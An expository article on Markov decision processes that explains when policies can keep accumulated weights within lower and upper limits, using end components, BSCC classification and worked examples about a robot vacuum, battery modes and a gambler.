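# Keeping accumulated rewards and penalties within limits in Markov decision processes

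## What does it mean to keep a running total within limits?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions step by step when the outcomes are partly random. At each step the process is in some state, the decision-maker picks one of the actions available there, and that choice fixes the probability of each possible next state. Operations researchers and roboticists use the model for planning. Computer scientists use it to prove that systems with random parts, such as communication protocols, behave as their designers intend. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot on a grid. The action "move east" usually takes the robot one square east, but with some probability its navigation fails and it ends up one square north.

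In many applications, each action also has a number attached, such as money earned or spent, energy stored or used, or a reward or penalty. These numbers add up as the process runs. In the tutorial slides *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Christel Baier interprets them as changes in a battery's energy level or as wins and losses on a share. In both cases, it is natural to ask whether some way of choosing actions keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit for as long as the process runs, possibly forever.

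"Within limits" can mean several different guarantees, and one can be possible in a process where another is impossible. We need some terms to tell them apart.

### States, actions and totals

Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) contributed much to the theory of bounded totals in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*. Their MDPs have finite sets of states and actions, a probability for each possible transition, and a weight function. This function assigns an integer, which may be negative, to each pair of a state and an action available in that state.

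A robot vacuum cleaner makes a small example. It is either docked or away, and the weights count units of battery charge.

| State | Action | Weight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | search | −1 | docked with probability 1/2, otherwise still away |
| Docked | wait | 0 | docked |
| Docked | charge | +1 | docked |
| Docked | clean | −1 | away |

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the process can produce. The running total W(n) is the sum of the first n weights along the run, with W(0) = 0. For the robot, it measures how far the charge has moved from its starting level. If the robot starts away from the dock and finds it on its third search, its total on arrival is −3. If it then charges once and waits forever, the total rises to −2 and stays there.

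A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. It is also called a strategy, controller or scheduler; Baier and colleagues prefer "scheduler". A memoryless policy looks only at the current state, as in "search when away, wait when docked". A policy with memory can also count the searches and later charge by exactly that number. Some policies choose their actions at random, but "policy" alone means a deterministic one, which picks a single action after each history.

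Fixing a policy removes every choice and leaves a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. The chain has the same states as the MDP if the policy is memoryless. For a policy with memory, Brázdil and colleagues use whole histories as the states, so the chain has infinitely many.

The probability of a finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probabilities of events over infinite runs. An event happens almost surely if its probability is one, which is weaker than happening on every run. For example, a robot that keeps searching finds its dock almost surely, because the probability of n failures in a row is 1/2^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The run on which every search fails is still a run of the process.

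### Where runs settle

A set of states in a Markov chain is strongly connected if the chain can get from each state in the set to every other. A bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) is a strongly connected set that the chain cannot leave. In a finite chain, a run almost surely enters a BSCC and then visits each of its states infinitely often. Under the policy "search when away, wait when docked", the only BSCC is the docked state. The away state is also strongly connected, since the robot can remain there after a failed search, but it is not a BSCC because the robot can leave it. If the robot cleans whenever it is docked, the two states together form one BSCC.

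An MDP has many policies and therefore many chains, some of them infinite. End components do for the whole MDP what BSCCs do for a single chain. An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of these states, a non-empty set of permitted actions. It has to meet two conditions:

- Every state that a permitted action can lead to, with whatever positive probability, lies in the set.
- The permitted actions connect each state of the set to every other.

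A policy that keeps to the permitted actions can therefore stay in the set forever while reaching every state in it. The robot has seven end components. Three consist of the docked state with waiting, charging or both. The other four consist of both states with searching and cleaning, plus waiting, charging, both or neither. The away state alone is not an end component, because its only action has an even chance of ending at the dock.

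If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component, meaning one that no larger end component contains. Algorithms can find all the maximal end components in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The robot example has only one maximal end component, which is the entire process.

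End components are important because of a theorem that goes back to Luca de Alfaro in 1997. *Revelations* (2024), a paper on decision processes whose state is only partly visible, restates it in two parts. Under every policy, the state-action pairs that occur infinitely often on a run almost surely form an end component. Conversely, from every state of every end component, some policy almost surely makes exactly that component's pairs occur infinitely often.

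The pairs that recur in a run almost surely form an end component. An MDP has finitely many pairs, so from some step onwards the run uses only recurring ones. These pairs connect all the recurring states, because the run keeps moving among them. If the run takes an action infinitely often in some state, and that action leads to state t with probability p > 0, then the run almost surely reaches t infinitely often. So every state that a recurring pair can lead to also recurs. Conversely, a policy can almost surely make every pair in an end component recur by rotating through the permitted actions each time it returns to a state.

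A run takes finitely many steps to settle in an end component, and those steps change the running total by a finite amount. Whether the total stays bounded afterwards depends on what the policy does inside that end component. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, use the theorem to reason about infinitely many runs by examining finitely many end components.

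Maximal end components are too coarse for analysing boundedness. The robot's single maximal end component contains a smaller one in which the total never changes (docked and waiting), one in which it rises without bound (docked and charging), and one in which it falls without bound (alternating between cleaning and searching). Zero end components, in which every cycle has total weight 0, matter most for boundedness.

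The mean payoff of a run also helps to sort them. It is the run's long-run average weight per step, the limit of W(n)/n. Since this average may keep fluctuating, a definition has to specify the upper or lower limit. Baier and colleagues use the upper limit (the limit superior), while Chatterjee and Doyen use the lower one and add that their results hold for both.

A bounded total forces the mean payoff to be 0, because a bounded number divided by n tends to 0, but a mean payoff of 0 does not guarantee a bounded total. Suppose the robot cleans, searches until it is docked, recharges exactly what the trip used, and repeats this forever. The total returns to 0 after each trip, and the mean payoff is almost surely 0. But the trips vary in length, and for any number k, almost surely some trip has more than k failed searches. The total will therefore almost surely fall below any given lower limit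 at some point.

### What "bounded" can mean

Given a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the running total W(n) is always bounded if L ≤ W(n) ≤ U at every step n. It is eventually bounded if these inequalities hold at all but finitely many steps. An eventually bounded total can go outside the limits by any amount at first, but from some step on it must stay within them.

Baier and colleagues use the eventual version in their appendix. They call a run (L,U)-bounded if its total lies between L and U for all but finitely many n. L can be minus infinity and U can be plus infinity, so the definition also covers cases with only one limit. Readers from applied fields may expect "bounded" to mean "always bounded", which can be a very different condition.

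The right kind of limit depends on what the running total represents. A robot stops when its battery runs out, even if it would have gained charge later, so its battery level must stay within limits at every step. Eventual limits are enough for an account that only has to balance in the long run.

Both versions forbid the total from going above the ceiling, but real stores often just lose any surplus once they are full. *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives* (Mayr, Schewe and colleagues, 2017) gives rechargeable batteries and storage lakes as examples. It models a store of size s by requiring that no stretch of the run use up more than s units, so only an empty store counts as a failure. A run that charges forever satisfies this condition, although its uncapped total rises beyond every U.

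Baier and colleagues also distinguish policies by how likely their runs are to meet the limits. From a given starting state, a policy is almost-surely (L,U)-bounded if its runs meet the limits with probability one, and probably (L,U)-bounded if they do so with positive probability. "Probably" is a technical term here, so even a probability of one in a billion is enough.

The limits L and U can be fixed in advance, so that almost every run must respect the same pair. A weaker requirement is that almost every run has some limits of its own, which may differ from run to run. Under this weaker requirement, it makes no difference whether the total must stay within the limits always or only from some point on, because if the total lies in [L,U] with finitely many exceptions, a wider interval also contains the exceptions. The two conditions differ only when many runs must share one pair of limits.

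To see how much the order matters, suppose that the dock has lost power, so the charge action is unavailable, and that the robot starts in the away state. It searches a random number N of times, losing 1 unit each time, and then waits at weight 0. N is almost surely finite, and the total then stays at −N forever, so almost every run is bounded. But for any floor −k proposed for all runs, there is probability 1/2^k that the first k searches all fail, in which case the robot has to search again and its total ends up below −k. Therefore no single lower limit holds for almost all runs, even in the eventual sense. No policy can avoid this, because the away state offers only one action and no action at the unpowered dock raises the total.

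Baier and colleagues use a process of this shape, with three state-action pairs, to show how far one of their lemmas extends. According to the lemma, if the runs that are bounded from below, each by a limit of its own, together have positive probability, then some single integer L is an eventual lower limit for a set of runs with positive probability. To prove this, write the runs bounded from below as the union, over all integers L, of the runs bounded from below by L. This union is countable, and a countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero, so at least one of the sets must have positive probability.

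This argument does not show that any single floor holds with probability one. In the robot's case, the floor −k holds in a proportion 1 − 1/2^k of the runs, which approaches one as k grows but never reaches it. The proportion is 1/2 for k = 1, 7/8 for k = 3 and 1,023/1,024 for k = 10.

The same example shows that the existence of an almost-surely bounded policy can depend on the starting state, even in a strongly connected MDP. The robot at the unpowered dock can wait there and keep its total at exactly 0, so limits of [0,0] work. From the away state no common limits work, although the two states can reach each other. The existence of a probably bounded policy does not depend on the starting state in a strongly connected MDP. If such a policy exists from one state, then from any other state a policy can follow a fixed path to that state with positive probability, after which the old limits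 apply, shifted by the weight of the path.

Chatterjee and Doyen describe a related case in terms of starting credit, which corresponds to −L when the limit must hold at every step. In their Markov chain, the mean payoff almost surely meets its target of at least 0, yet any starting credit runs out with positive probability. Meeting a mean-payoff target therefore doesn't guarantee that some finite starting credit is enough.

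Expected values can be similarly misleading. The robot searches 2 times on average, so it would satisfy a constraint that caps its expected cost at 2. Such constraints are common in safe reinforcement learning. Yet for every fixed budget, some runs exceed it.

Baier and colleagues define "almost-surely bounded from below" with a single L for all runs, but in their remark on this example they apply the phrase to the policy of searching and then waiting, whose limits depend on the run. The difference matters when reading their theorems because some statements hold for one sense and fail for the other.

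If the power returns, the robot can recharge, and a policy can then also meet some of the remaining guarantees without meeting the others. The table compares four policies, with "yes" meaning that the guarantee holds almost surely.

| Start | Policy | Each run has limits of its own | One pair of limits for all runs, eventually | One pair of limits for all runs, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | wait forever | yes | yes | yes |
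| Away | search until docked, recharge the units spent, then wait | yes | yes | no |
| Away | search until docked, then wait | yes | no | no |
| Docked | clean, search, recharge the units spent, and repeat forever | no | no | no |

The policy that recharges once and then waits brings the total back to exactly 0 on almost every run, so even the limits [0,0] hold eventually. Neither these limits nor any wider ones hold always, because the search before recharging can take the total below any floor. On some of those runs, a robot with a real battery would go flat before reaching the dock.

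### When probability one amounts to certainty

Almost-sure guarantees usually allow exceptions of probability zero. Baier's slides illustrate this with two computer processes that compete for a shared resource. When both are waiting, a coin toss decides which goes first. The processes never use the resource at the same time on any run, because no sequence of steps leads to a state where they do. A waiting process almost surely gets its turn eventually, but not on all runs, because the coin could favour the competitor every time.

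A policy keeps the total within [L,U] at every step almost surely if and only if no possible run of the policy breaks the limits. If no possible run breaks them, the policy stays within them with probability 1. For the other direction, suppose that some possible run breaks the limits. Then W(n) falls below L or rises above U at some step n, and every run that shares the first n steps also breaks the limits, whatever happens later. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen and van den Bogaard, 2022) gives the probability of such a finite beginning as the starting probability multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy takes the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. On a possible run every factor is positive, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The policy therefore breaks the limits with positive probability,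 so it does not stay within them almost surely.

The energy objective requires that the starting credit plus the running total never fall below zero. Chatterjee and Doyen conclude that a policy meets this objective almost surely exactly when it wins a two-player game in which an opponent picks the random outcomes and tries to exhaust the credit. If the opponent can defeat the policy, it does so after finitely many moves, and in the MDP those same outcomes occur by chance with positive probability. The same argument works for all safety objectives, which are requirements that can only fail at some finite step.

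This guarantee therefore depends only on which probabilities are positive, not on their size. Once the robot leaves the dock, no finite battery can guarantee its return, so a policy that must respect a fixed lower limit at every step can never let it clean. The same would be true if each search failed with a chance of one in a million instead of one in two, but not if the robot were certain to find the dock by, say, its fifth search.

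With two finite limits, policies can push the risk arbitrarily close to zero only if some policy removes it entirely. Doyen and van den Bogaard cite the general fact for safety objectives in a finite MDP: if policies can keep the process inside a given set of states with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some policy keeps it there for certain. This applies to totals because a total between L and U can take only U − L + 1 values, so the state and total together form a finite process. For example, a robot that starts away with a floor of −5 faces a risk of 1/32, the chance of five failed searches, and no policy lowers it.

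None of this extends to eventual limits. If the robot searches, recharges what it spent and then waits, its total is eventually 0 almost surely. If every search fails, the total falls forever, which is possible but has probability zero. No finite beginning of a run can violate an eventual limit, because the total still has time to come back. Deciding whether it does requires knowing how the total behaves in the long run.

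## What does the running total do once the policy is fixed?

Fixing a memoryless policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain in which every state has a single weight. This weight is added to the total each time the run leaves that state. The long-run behaviour of the total then depends on which bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) the run ends up in.

Baier and colleagues sort BSCCs in a lemma that they call folklore, citing *Ratio and Weight Quantiles* by Krähmann, Schubert and colleagues (2015). The full proofs are in a diploma thesis, Schubert's *Ratio and Weight Objectives in Annotated Markov Chains* (2015). Its running example is a battery-powered system that goes through a start-up phase and then settles in one of three operating modes. Each mode is a BSCC with three states and the same probabilities:

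- State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3, with probability 1/2 each.
- State 2 always leads to state 3.
- State 3 leads to state 1 or back to itself, with probability 1/2 each.

Leaving state 1 or state 2 uses 2 units of charge, and leaving state 3 adds charge. The modes differ only in how much it adds: 2 units in the strong mode, 1 unit in the weak mode, and in the medium mode 2 units on one of the two transitions and 1 on the other. (Schubert puts weights on transitions instead of states, but the classification is the same.)

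### Cutting a run at its returns

We can divide a run into the stretches between its visits to a state s in a BSCC. The probabilities of future steps depend only on the current state, so these stretches are independent and follow the same distribution. The total at successive visits to s is therefore a random walk, meaning a sum of independent steps with the same distribution.

In the strong mode, let s be state 3. With probability 1/2, the system stays there and gains 2 units in one step. With probability 1/4, it goes through state 1 and returns after two steps with no net change. With probability 1/4, it goes through states 1 and 2 and returns after three steps with a loss of 2 units. Each return to s gains 1/2 unit and takes 7/4 steps on average, so the system gains an average of 2/7 of a unit per step.

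In every BSCC, the mean payoff is the expected gain per return divided by the expected number of steps per return. The expected number of steps is finite in a finite BSCC, so the mean payoff and the expected gain have the same sign. In the medium mode, both are 0. In the weak mode, the system loses an average of 1/2 unit per return, so its mean payoff is −2/7.

By the law of large numbers, W(n)/n almost surely tends to the mean payoff m. If m is positive, the total almost surely exceeds mn/2 from some step on, so it tends to plus infinity. If m is negative, it almost surely tends to minus infinity. A total that tends to plus infinity can still fall first. In the strong mode, the system has probability 1/4^k of taking the losing route k times in a row, which lowers the total by 2k units.

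If m is 0, the law of large numbers implies only that the total grows more slowly than n, so two very different behaviours are still possible.

### A fair coin and a fixed alternation

Two chains each have one state with weight +1 and one with weight −1. In the first chain, each state always leads to the other. In the second, a fair coin picks the next state. Both chains spend half their time in each state in the long run, so both have mean payoff 0. If both start in the +1 state, the first chain's total alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while the second chain's total almost surely goes above every upper limit and below every lower one.

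Every cycle in the alternating chain has weight 0. The coin chain can also stay in the +1 state, which is a cycle of weight 1, and a single cycle of nonzero weight in a BSCC is enough to make the total unbounded. Suppose a BSCC has a cycle of weight c ≠ 0 through some state s, and take any limits L and U. Choose k so that k|c| > U − L. Going round the cycle k times moves the total by more than the distance between the limits, so the total must be outside them before or after. Whenever the run is in s, it has the same positive probability of going round the cycle k times next. It returns to s infinitely often, so it almost surely does this infinitely often, and the total is not even eventually bounded.

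This argument works for any mean payoff. When the mean payoff is 0, the total also almost surely passes every limit in both directions, infinitely often. The nonzero cycle consists of one or more returns to s, so at least one possible return has a nonzero gain. Since the gains average 0, some must be positive and some negative. Schubert applies a theorem about random walks with integer steps: if the walk's average per step tends to 0, it almost surely hits every reachable value infinitely often. These values include a, 2a, 3a and so on, which the walk can reach by repeating a return that gains a units, and −b, −2b, −3b and so on, which it can reach by repeating one that loses b units. Baier and colleagues call a BSCC with mean payoff 0 and a nonzero cycle gambling. The medium mode is an example, so it eventually drains a battery of any size, even though it charges as much as it uses on average.

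Large swings in the running total can take a long time to appear. *Asymptotic Complexity Estimates for Probabilistic Programs and their VASS Abstractions* (Ajdarów and Kučera, 2023) analyses a program that starts with a number N and adds or subtracts 1 by a fair coin toss until it reaches 0. The program stops with probability one, but its expected running time is infinite for every N ≥ 1. It typically takes about N² steps, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the probability that it takes between N^(2−ε) and N^(2+ε) steps tends to one as N grows. In trial runs with N = 10, about 75% stopped within 1,000 iterations and about 90% within 10,000. A 1,000-step simulation would therefore miss the breach of a limit ten units away about a quarter of the time.

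The possible behaviours in a BSCC are:

| Type of BSCC | Mean payoff | Has a nonzero cycle | Running total, almost surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | positive | yes | tends to plus infinity |
| Negatively pumping | negative | yes | tends to minus infinity |
| Gambling | 0 | yes | passes every upper and lower limit infinitely often |
| Zero BSCC | 0 | no | stays bounded |

Ajdarów and Kučera define the same types by how the running total changes between two visits to a state, and call them increasing, decreasing, unbounded-zero and bounded-zero. *Efficient Analysis of Polynomial Asymptotic Estimates for VASS MDPs* (2025) applies this classification to programs with several counters by removing all but one and classifying what remains.

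Within a BSCC, either almost every run has a bounded total or almost none does. The total is bounded when every cycle weighs 0, which depends only on the weights and on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Whether a BSCC is gambling does depend on the exact probabilities. For example, a coin that adds 1 with probability 0.501 and subtracts 1 otherwise is not gambling, because its mean payoff is 0.002 and its total goes to plus infinity. The coin's total is unbounded whatever its bias.

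### The total as a height

In a zero BSCC, the total depends only on where the run started and where it is now. Any path from s to t forms a cycle with any path back from t to s, and this cycle has weight 0. All paths from s to t therefore have the same weight, w(s,t), and w(t,s) = −w(s,t). A run that started in s has total w(s,t) whenever it is in t.

Heights on a map work the same way, since all roads from one village to another have the same net climb. We can give each state x a height g(x), with one state at height 0, so that w(s,t) = g(t) − g(s). We call g a potential.

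For example, suppose that s leads to t with weight +3, t leads to u with weight −2, and u leads back to s with weight −1. The cycle weighs 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. A run from s has total 0 in s, 3 in t and 1 in u, so the tightest interval is [0,3]. Other starting states shift the interval:

| Start | Total in s | Total in t | Total in u | Tightest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 3 | 1 | [0,3] |
| t | −3 | 0 | −2 | [−3,0] |
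| u | −1 | 2 | 0 | [−1,2] |

The run visits every state infinitely often, so it keeps returning to both ends of its interval. No narrower limits work, even eventually.

A zero BSCC can also involve chance. Suppose we add a fourth state v to the example, with weight −3 and a transition back to s, and a fair coin toss in s decides between t and v. Both cycles weigh 0, and the total in v is 3, the same as in t, because the run reaches both states by adding the weight of s. If we now change the weight of t to −1 and that of v to −4, the cycle through t and u weighs +1 and the cycle through v weighs −1. Each return to s then changes the total by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the BSCC is gambling.

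Alsmeyer and Buckmann (2016) prove the same classification in *Fluctuation theory for Markov random walks*. The total is a difference of heights exactly when every return to some state adds 0, and every state then has this property. Otherwise the total tends to plus infinity, tends to minus infinity or oscillates between the two. Their results also cover chains with infinitely many states if the expected return time to each state is finite, although the heights in those chains can be unbounded.

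This can happen when a policy has unlimited memory. The robot that cleans, searches for its dock, recharges exactly what the trip used, and sets off again follows such a policy. The policy has to remember how many units the robot has used, so its chain needs a separate state for each number. Every cycle in this chain weighs 0, but neither the heights nor the total has a lower limit. A policy with finite memory avoids this problem because pairing each state with each possible memory content gives a finite chain.

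### Limits for the whole chain

If each run may have its own limits, the probability that a run is bounded equals the probability that it ends in a zero BSCC. Almost every run is therefore bounded exactly when every BSCC reachable from the starting state is a zero BSCC.

A single pair of limits holds for almost all runs exactly when every reachable cycle has total weight 0, including cycles that a run eventually leaves for good.

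Suppose first that every reachable cycle has total weight 0. Deleting a cycle from a finite path then leaves the path's weight unchanged, and we can keep deleting cycles until the path visits no state twice. A finite chain has only finitely many such paths, so their smallest and largest weights bound the running total of every run.

Now suppose that some reachable cycle has weight c ≠ 0. If it lies in a BSCC, the runs that enter this BSCC are almost surely unbounded. If it lies outside, the run can, with positive probability, go round it any number k of times before moving on to a BSCC. This shifts all later totals by kc, and a large enough k takes them outside any fixed limits. The robot that searches for an unpowered dock and then waits fails because each failed search is a cycle of weight −1, even though its only BSCC is a zero BSCC. Schubert's battery system has a similar loop in its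 start-up phase, which gains 2 units each time round. The total at the end of this phase can be as low as 8 but has no maximum. Even if all three operating modes were zero BSCCs, no upper limit would hold for almost all runs.

This proof rules out eventual limits as well as permanent ones, so a finite chain has a common pair of eventual limits exactly when it has a common pair of permanent limits. The robot that searches, recharges what it spent and then waits has eventual limits but no permanent ones. Its policy needs unlimited memory, so its chain is not finite.

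The tightest eventual limits can still differ from the tightest permanent limits. Suppose a run starts in a state r with weight −10, which leads with equal probability to a state with weight +15 or one with weight +5. Both of these lead to s in the original three-state cycle. The run enters the cycle with a total of 5 or −5, and its total then stays in [5,8] or [−5,−2], respectively. The tightest eventual limits for all runs are therefore [−5,8]. The tightest permanent limits are [−10,8], because they must also include the total of −10 after the first step.

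When every reachable cycle weighs 0, the tightest permanent limits are the smallest and largest weights of any path from the starting state. For eventual limits, only paths that end in a BSCC count. Schubert computes the smallest weights with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in graphs with negative weights. Running it again with the sign of every weight reversed gives the largest weights. Both computations take polynomial time.

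## Which end components let a policy keep the total bounded?

In a finite Markov chain, each BSCC has a single type. An end component of an MDP can show the behaviour of several types, because different policies turn it into different chains. In the robot's single maximal end component, for example, the total can stay constant, rise or fall, depending on the policy. The type of an end component therefore depends on which behaviours some policy can produce.

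### Four kinds of end component

Baier and colleagues treat an end component as a strongly connected MDP in its own right, so a policy may use only its permitted actions. They distinguish four kinds:

- An end component is pumping if some policy makes the total tend to plus infinity almost surely.
- It is weight-divergent if some policy makes the total exceed every upper limit almost surely, even if the total keeps falling back.
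- It is gambling if its maximal mean payoff is 0 and some policy makes the total pass every upper and every lower limit almost surely.
- It is bounded if some policy keeps the total between two limits.

Reversing all the signs gives negative versions of the first two kinds.

An end component can be of more than one kind. Suppose a gambler can either rest, at weight 0, or bet one unit on a fair coin. Weights belong to actions, not outcomes, so the model has one state for a won bet, whose only action has weight +1, and one for a lost bet, whose only action has weight −1. If the gambler bets forever, the total passes every limit in both directions, so this end component is both gambling and weight-divergent. It is also bounded, because the gambler can rest forever.

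Weight-divergence matters most when a policy can leave the end component for some goal. Baier and colleagues show that the minimal expected total on reaching a goal is finite exactly when no end component is negatively weight-divergent. In a negatively weight-divergent end component, a policy can wait until the total has fallen by any chosen amount and then leave. Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, use the corresponding positive condition when some runs never reach the goal and count as 0. The maximal expectation is then finite exactly when no end component is positively weight-divergent.

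Part of the classification is older. In *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues studied controlled queues and gamblers' fortunes using a counter that changes by at most 1 per step. They showed that a memoryless policy can maximise the probability that the counter exceeds every limit, and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. *One-Counter Stochastic Games* (2010) shows similarly that if a finite-memory policy makes the counter tend to plus infinity almost surely from every state, some memoryless policy does too. Baier and colleagues extended the analysis to arbitrary integer weights and added tests for gambling and boundedness, for which they knew of no earlier algorithms. Unlike both kinds of divergence, boundedness sometimes requires memory.

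### What the mean payoff decides

Each end component has a minimal and a maximal expected mean payoff. Memoryless policies attain both, and neither depends on the starting state. Their signs settle most cases:

| Minimum | Maximum | Can a policy keep the total bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | no, the total always tends to plus infinity |
| negative | negative | no, the total always tends to minus infinity |
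| negative or 0 | 0 | exactly when there is a zero end component |
| 0 | positive | exactly when there is a zero end component |
| negative | positive | yes if there is a zero end component, otherwise it depends |

The first two rows follow from a standard fact about MDPs. Under every policy, even one with unlimited memory, the long-run average of almost every run lies between the minimum and the maximum. If both have the same sign, the total grows without bound in that direction, as it does in a BSCC with a nonzero mean payoff.

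Even when the maximum is negative, the total can rise before it falls. In an example from Piribauer and Baier, each round adds 1 or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If the rounds go on forever, the total almost surely tends to minus infinity, but the probability that it ever reaches +1 is 0.618 (the reciprocal of the golden ratio), and the probability that it ever reaches +n is 0.618^n. A policy can also leave for a goal between rounds. If runs that never leave count as 0, the best policy leaves when the total reaches 2, and its expected total is about 0.76. No policy that stays in the end component keeps the total bounded.

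### When the maximum is 0

If the maximal mean payoff is 0, Baier and colleagues prove that there are only two possibilities:

- The end component contains a zero end component, and some memoryless policy keeps the total bounded on almost every run.
- It contains no zero end component, and every policy makes the total fall below every lower limit almost surely.

If some policy has a positive probability, however small, of keeping the total above some floor from some step on, then a zero end component exists, and another policy keeps the total bounded both above and below with probability one. This holds even if the first policy puts no ceiling on the total.

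A zero end component is sufficient. A memoryless policy can almost surely reach it from every other state and, once inside, pick one permitted action per state. All cycles there have weight 0, so the total stays bounded from then on.

The limits may depend on the run, because the total can change by a random amount before the run reaches the zero end component. The robot that searches for an unpowered dock and then waits there is an example. Its maximal mean payoff is 0, and waiting at the dock is a zero end component. For runs that start in the zero end component, the same pair of limits works for every starting state.

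For the other direction, suppose that under some policy the total eventually stays within [L,U] with positive probability, where both limits are finite. This direction is harder because the policy may use its whole history in complicated ways. The proof extracts a memoryless policy from it.

1. Almost every run settles in some end component, and there are only finitely many. For at least one of them, call it E, there is a positive probability that the run settles in E and also keeps its total eventually within [L,U]. Call these the good runs.
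2. A good run visits every state s of E infinitely often. From some step on, the total at these visits can take only U − L + 1 values, so at least one value recurs infinitely often. Different good runs may have different recurring values. Let k(s) be the smallest value that recurs at s with positive probability.
3. Consider the good runs on which the total k(s) recurs at s. Only finitely many actions are available, so there is an action a(s) that the policy, with positive probability, takes infinitely often when it is in s with total k(s).
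4. Let w be the weight of a(s), and let t be any state to which a(s) can lead. Each time the policy takes a(s), it has the same positive chance of moving to t. Almost surely, it therefore arrives in t with total k(s) + w infinitely often. So k(s) + w is one of the values that recur at t with positive probability. Since k(t) is the smallest such value, k(t) ≤ k(s) + w, which means that w ≥ k(t) − k(s).
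5. Now take the memoryless policy that always chooses a(s) in s. Each step from s to t has weight at least k(t) − k(s). Around a cycle, these differences add up to 0, so the weight of the cycle is at least 0. The memoryless policy therefore has no negative cycle in E.
6. Take a BSCC of this policy in E. Its mean payoff is at least 0, because it has no negative cycle, and at most 0, because 0 is the maximum. A BSCC with mean payoff 0 is either gambling or a zero BSCC, and a gambling BSCC has negative cycles. It is therefore a zero BSCC, and so a zero end component.

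Suppose the gambler bets on a fair coin until one unit ahead and then rests forever. The total almost surely reaches +1, so the limits [1,1] hold from some step on, although the total may first fall below any given floor. The only total that recurs forever is 1, and the gambler rests there, so the construction produces the policy of always resting, which keeps the total at 0 from the start.

The robot at the unpowered dock shows why the proof takes the smallest recurring total. The robot starts away, searches and then waits. For the limits [−3,0], the good runs are those with one, two or three searches. Waiting is the recurring action, and the recurring total at the dock is −1, −2 or −3, depending on the run, so k(docked) = −3.

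### A correction that never rises on average

Baier and colleagues state the same result for a floor without a ceiling. Step 2 then needs an extra argument, because the total at s can take infinitely many values and might rise from visit to visit without ever repeating one. A method that Ajdarów and Kučera use for memoryless policies can supply this argument.

The idea is to add to the running total a correction h(s) that depends only on the current state. When the maximal mean payoff is 0, it is possible to choose the corrections so that no action raises the corrected total on average:

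h(s) ≥ (weight of the action) + (expected value of h in the next state).

For the robot at the unpowered dock, we can set h(docked) = 0 and h(away) = −2, because a robot that is away loses 2 units on average before it gets back. The actions then have the following effects:

| Action | Change in the total | Change in the corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | −1 | −3 |
| Search, dock found | −1 | +1 |
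| Search, dock not found | −1 | −1 |

Searching leaves the corrected total unchanged on average, while cleaning lowers it. Only waiting never changes it.

Ajdarów and Kučera show that every transition in a zero BSCC leaves the corrected total unchanged. They call a scaled version of this total the rank. In a zero BSCC, the corrected total returns to its old value whenever the run revisits a state. If some action lowered it on average, no other action could make up the loss. If an action left it unchanged on average but changed it by different amounts depending on the outcome, the total would fluctuate without limit. Conversely, if every transition in an end component leaves the corrected total unchanged, a step from s to t has weight h(s) − h(t). These differences cancel around a cycle, so every cycle has weight 0.

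The corrected total also works for policies with unlimited memory. It never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, and the size of its steps is limited, so on almost every run it either converges or falls below every limit. The running total is an integer and there are only finitely many corrections, so any two different values of the corrected total differ by at least some fixed amount. It can therefore converge only by becoming constant. From then on, the run uses only transitions that leave the corrected total unchanged, so the run has settled in a zero end component.

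When the maximum is 0, the probability that a policy's total is bounded from below therefore equals the probability that the run settles in a zero end component. On such a run, the total is eventually the same at every visit to a given state, as step 2 requires. The argument also shows that the total almost surely does not tend to plus infinity, even slowly enough for its average per step to tend to 0, because the corrected total would then rise without limit, which has probability zero. An end component is therefore pumping exactly when its maximal mean payoff is positive.

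If the maximum mean payoff is 0, two zero end components that share a state also always combine into a larger zero end component. Otherwise, both components would contain states s and t for which the path from s to t weighs more in one component than in the other. A policy could take the heavier path from s to t and return through the other component, gaining at least one unit per round on average. Its mean payoff would then be positive, which contradicts the maximum of 0.

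This can fail when the maximum is positive. Suppose one pair of actions leads from s to t with weight +1 and back with weight −1, and another pair does the same with weights +2 and −2. Each pair is a zero end component, but taking the +2 action out and the −1 action back gains 1 per round.

### When the minimum is 0

Multiplying every weight by −1 turns a minimum of 0 into a maximum of 0 and leaves the zero end components unchanged. So if the minimum is 0, a policy can again keep the total bounded exactly when a zero end component exists. Without one, the total almost surely exceeds every upper limit under every policy.

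If the minimum and maximum are both 0 and there is no zero end component, the total passes every limit in both directions under every policy. Suppose the gambler can no longer rest and must choose before each toss whether to stake 1 unit or 5. Both choices have an expected gain of 0, and every end component involves betting. So no staking system, even one that uses all previous results, can keep the gambler's total within fixed limits, or even above a floor that may differ from run to run.

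### When the signs differ

If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, a zero end component is still sufficient for boundedness, because a policy can go there and stay. For example, the robot with a powered dock has a minimum of −1 (cleaning and searching forever) and a maximum of +1 (charging forever), but it can also wait. A zero end component is no longer necessary, though, because a policy may be able to balance gains against losses.

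The simplest example, which Baier and colleagues also use, has one state and two actions that both return to it. One action adds 1 to the total and the other subtracts 1. Each action alone forms an end component, and so do the two together. All three end components have a cycle of nonzero weight, so none is a zero end component. But alternating the two actions, starting with +1, keeps the total in [0,1] at every step.

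The policy has to remember whether it last added or subtracted. A deterministic memoryless policy always chooses the same action, so its total tends to plus or minus infinity. Choosing at random each time produces the coin chain from the previous section, whose total is unbounded whatever the coin's bias.

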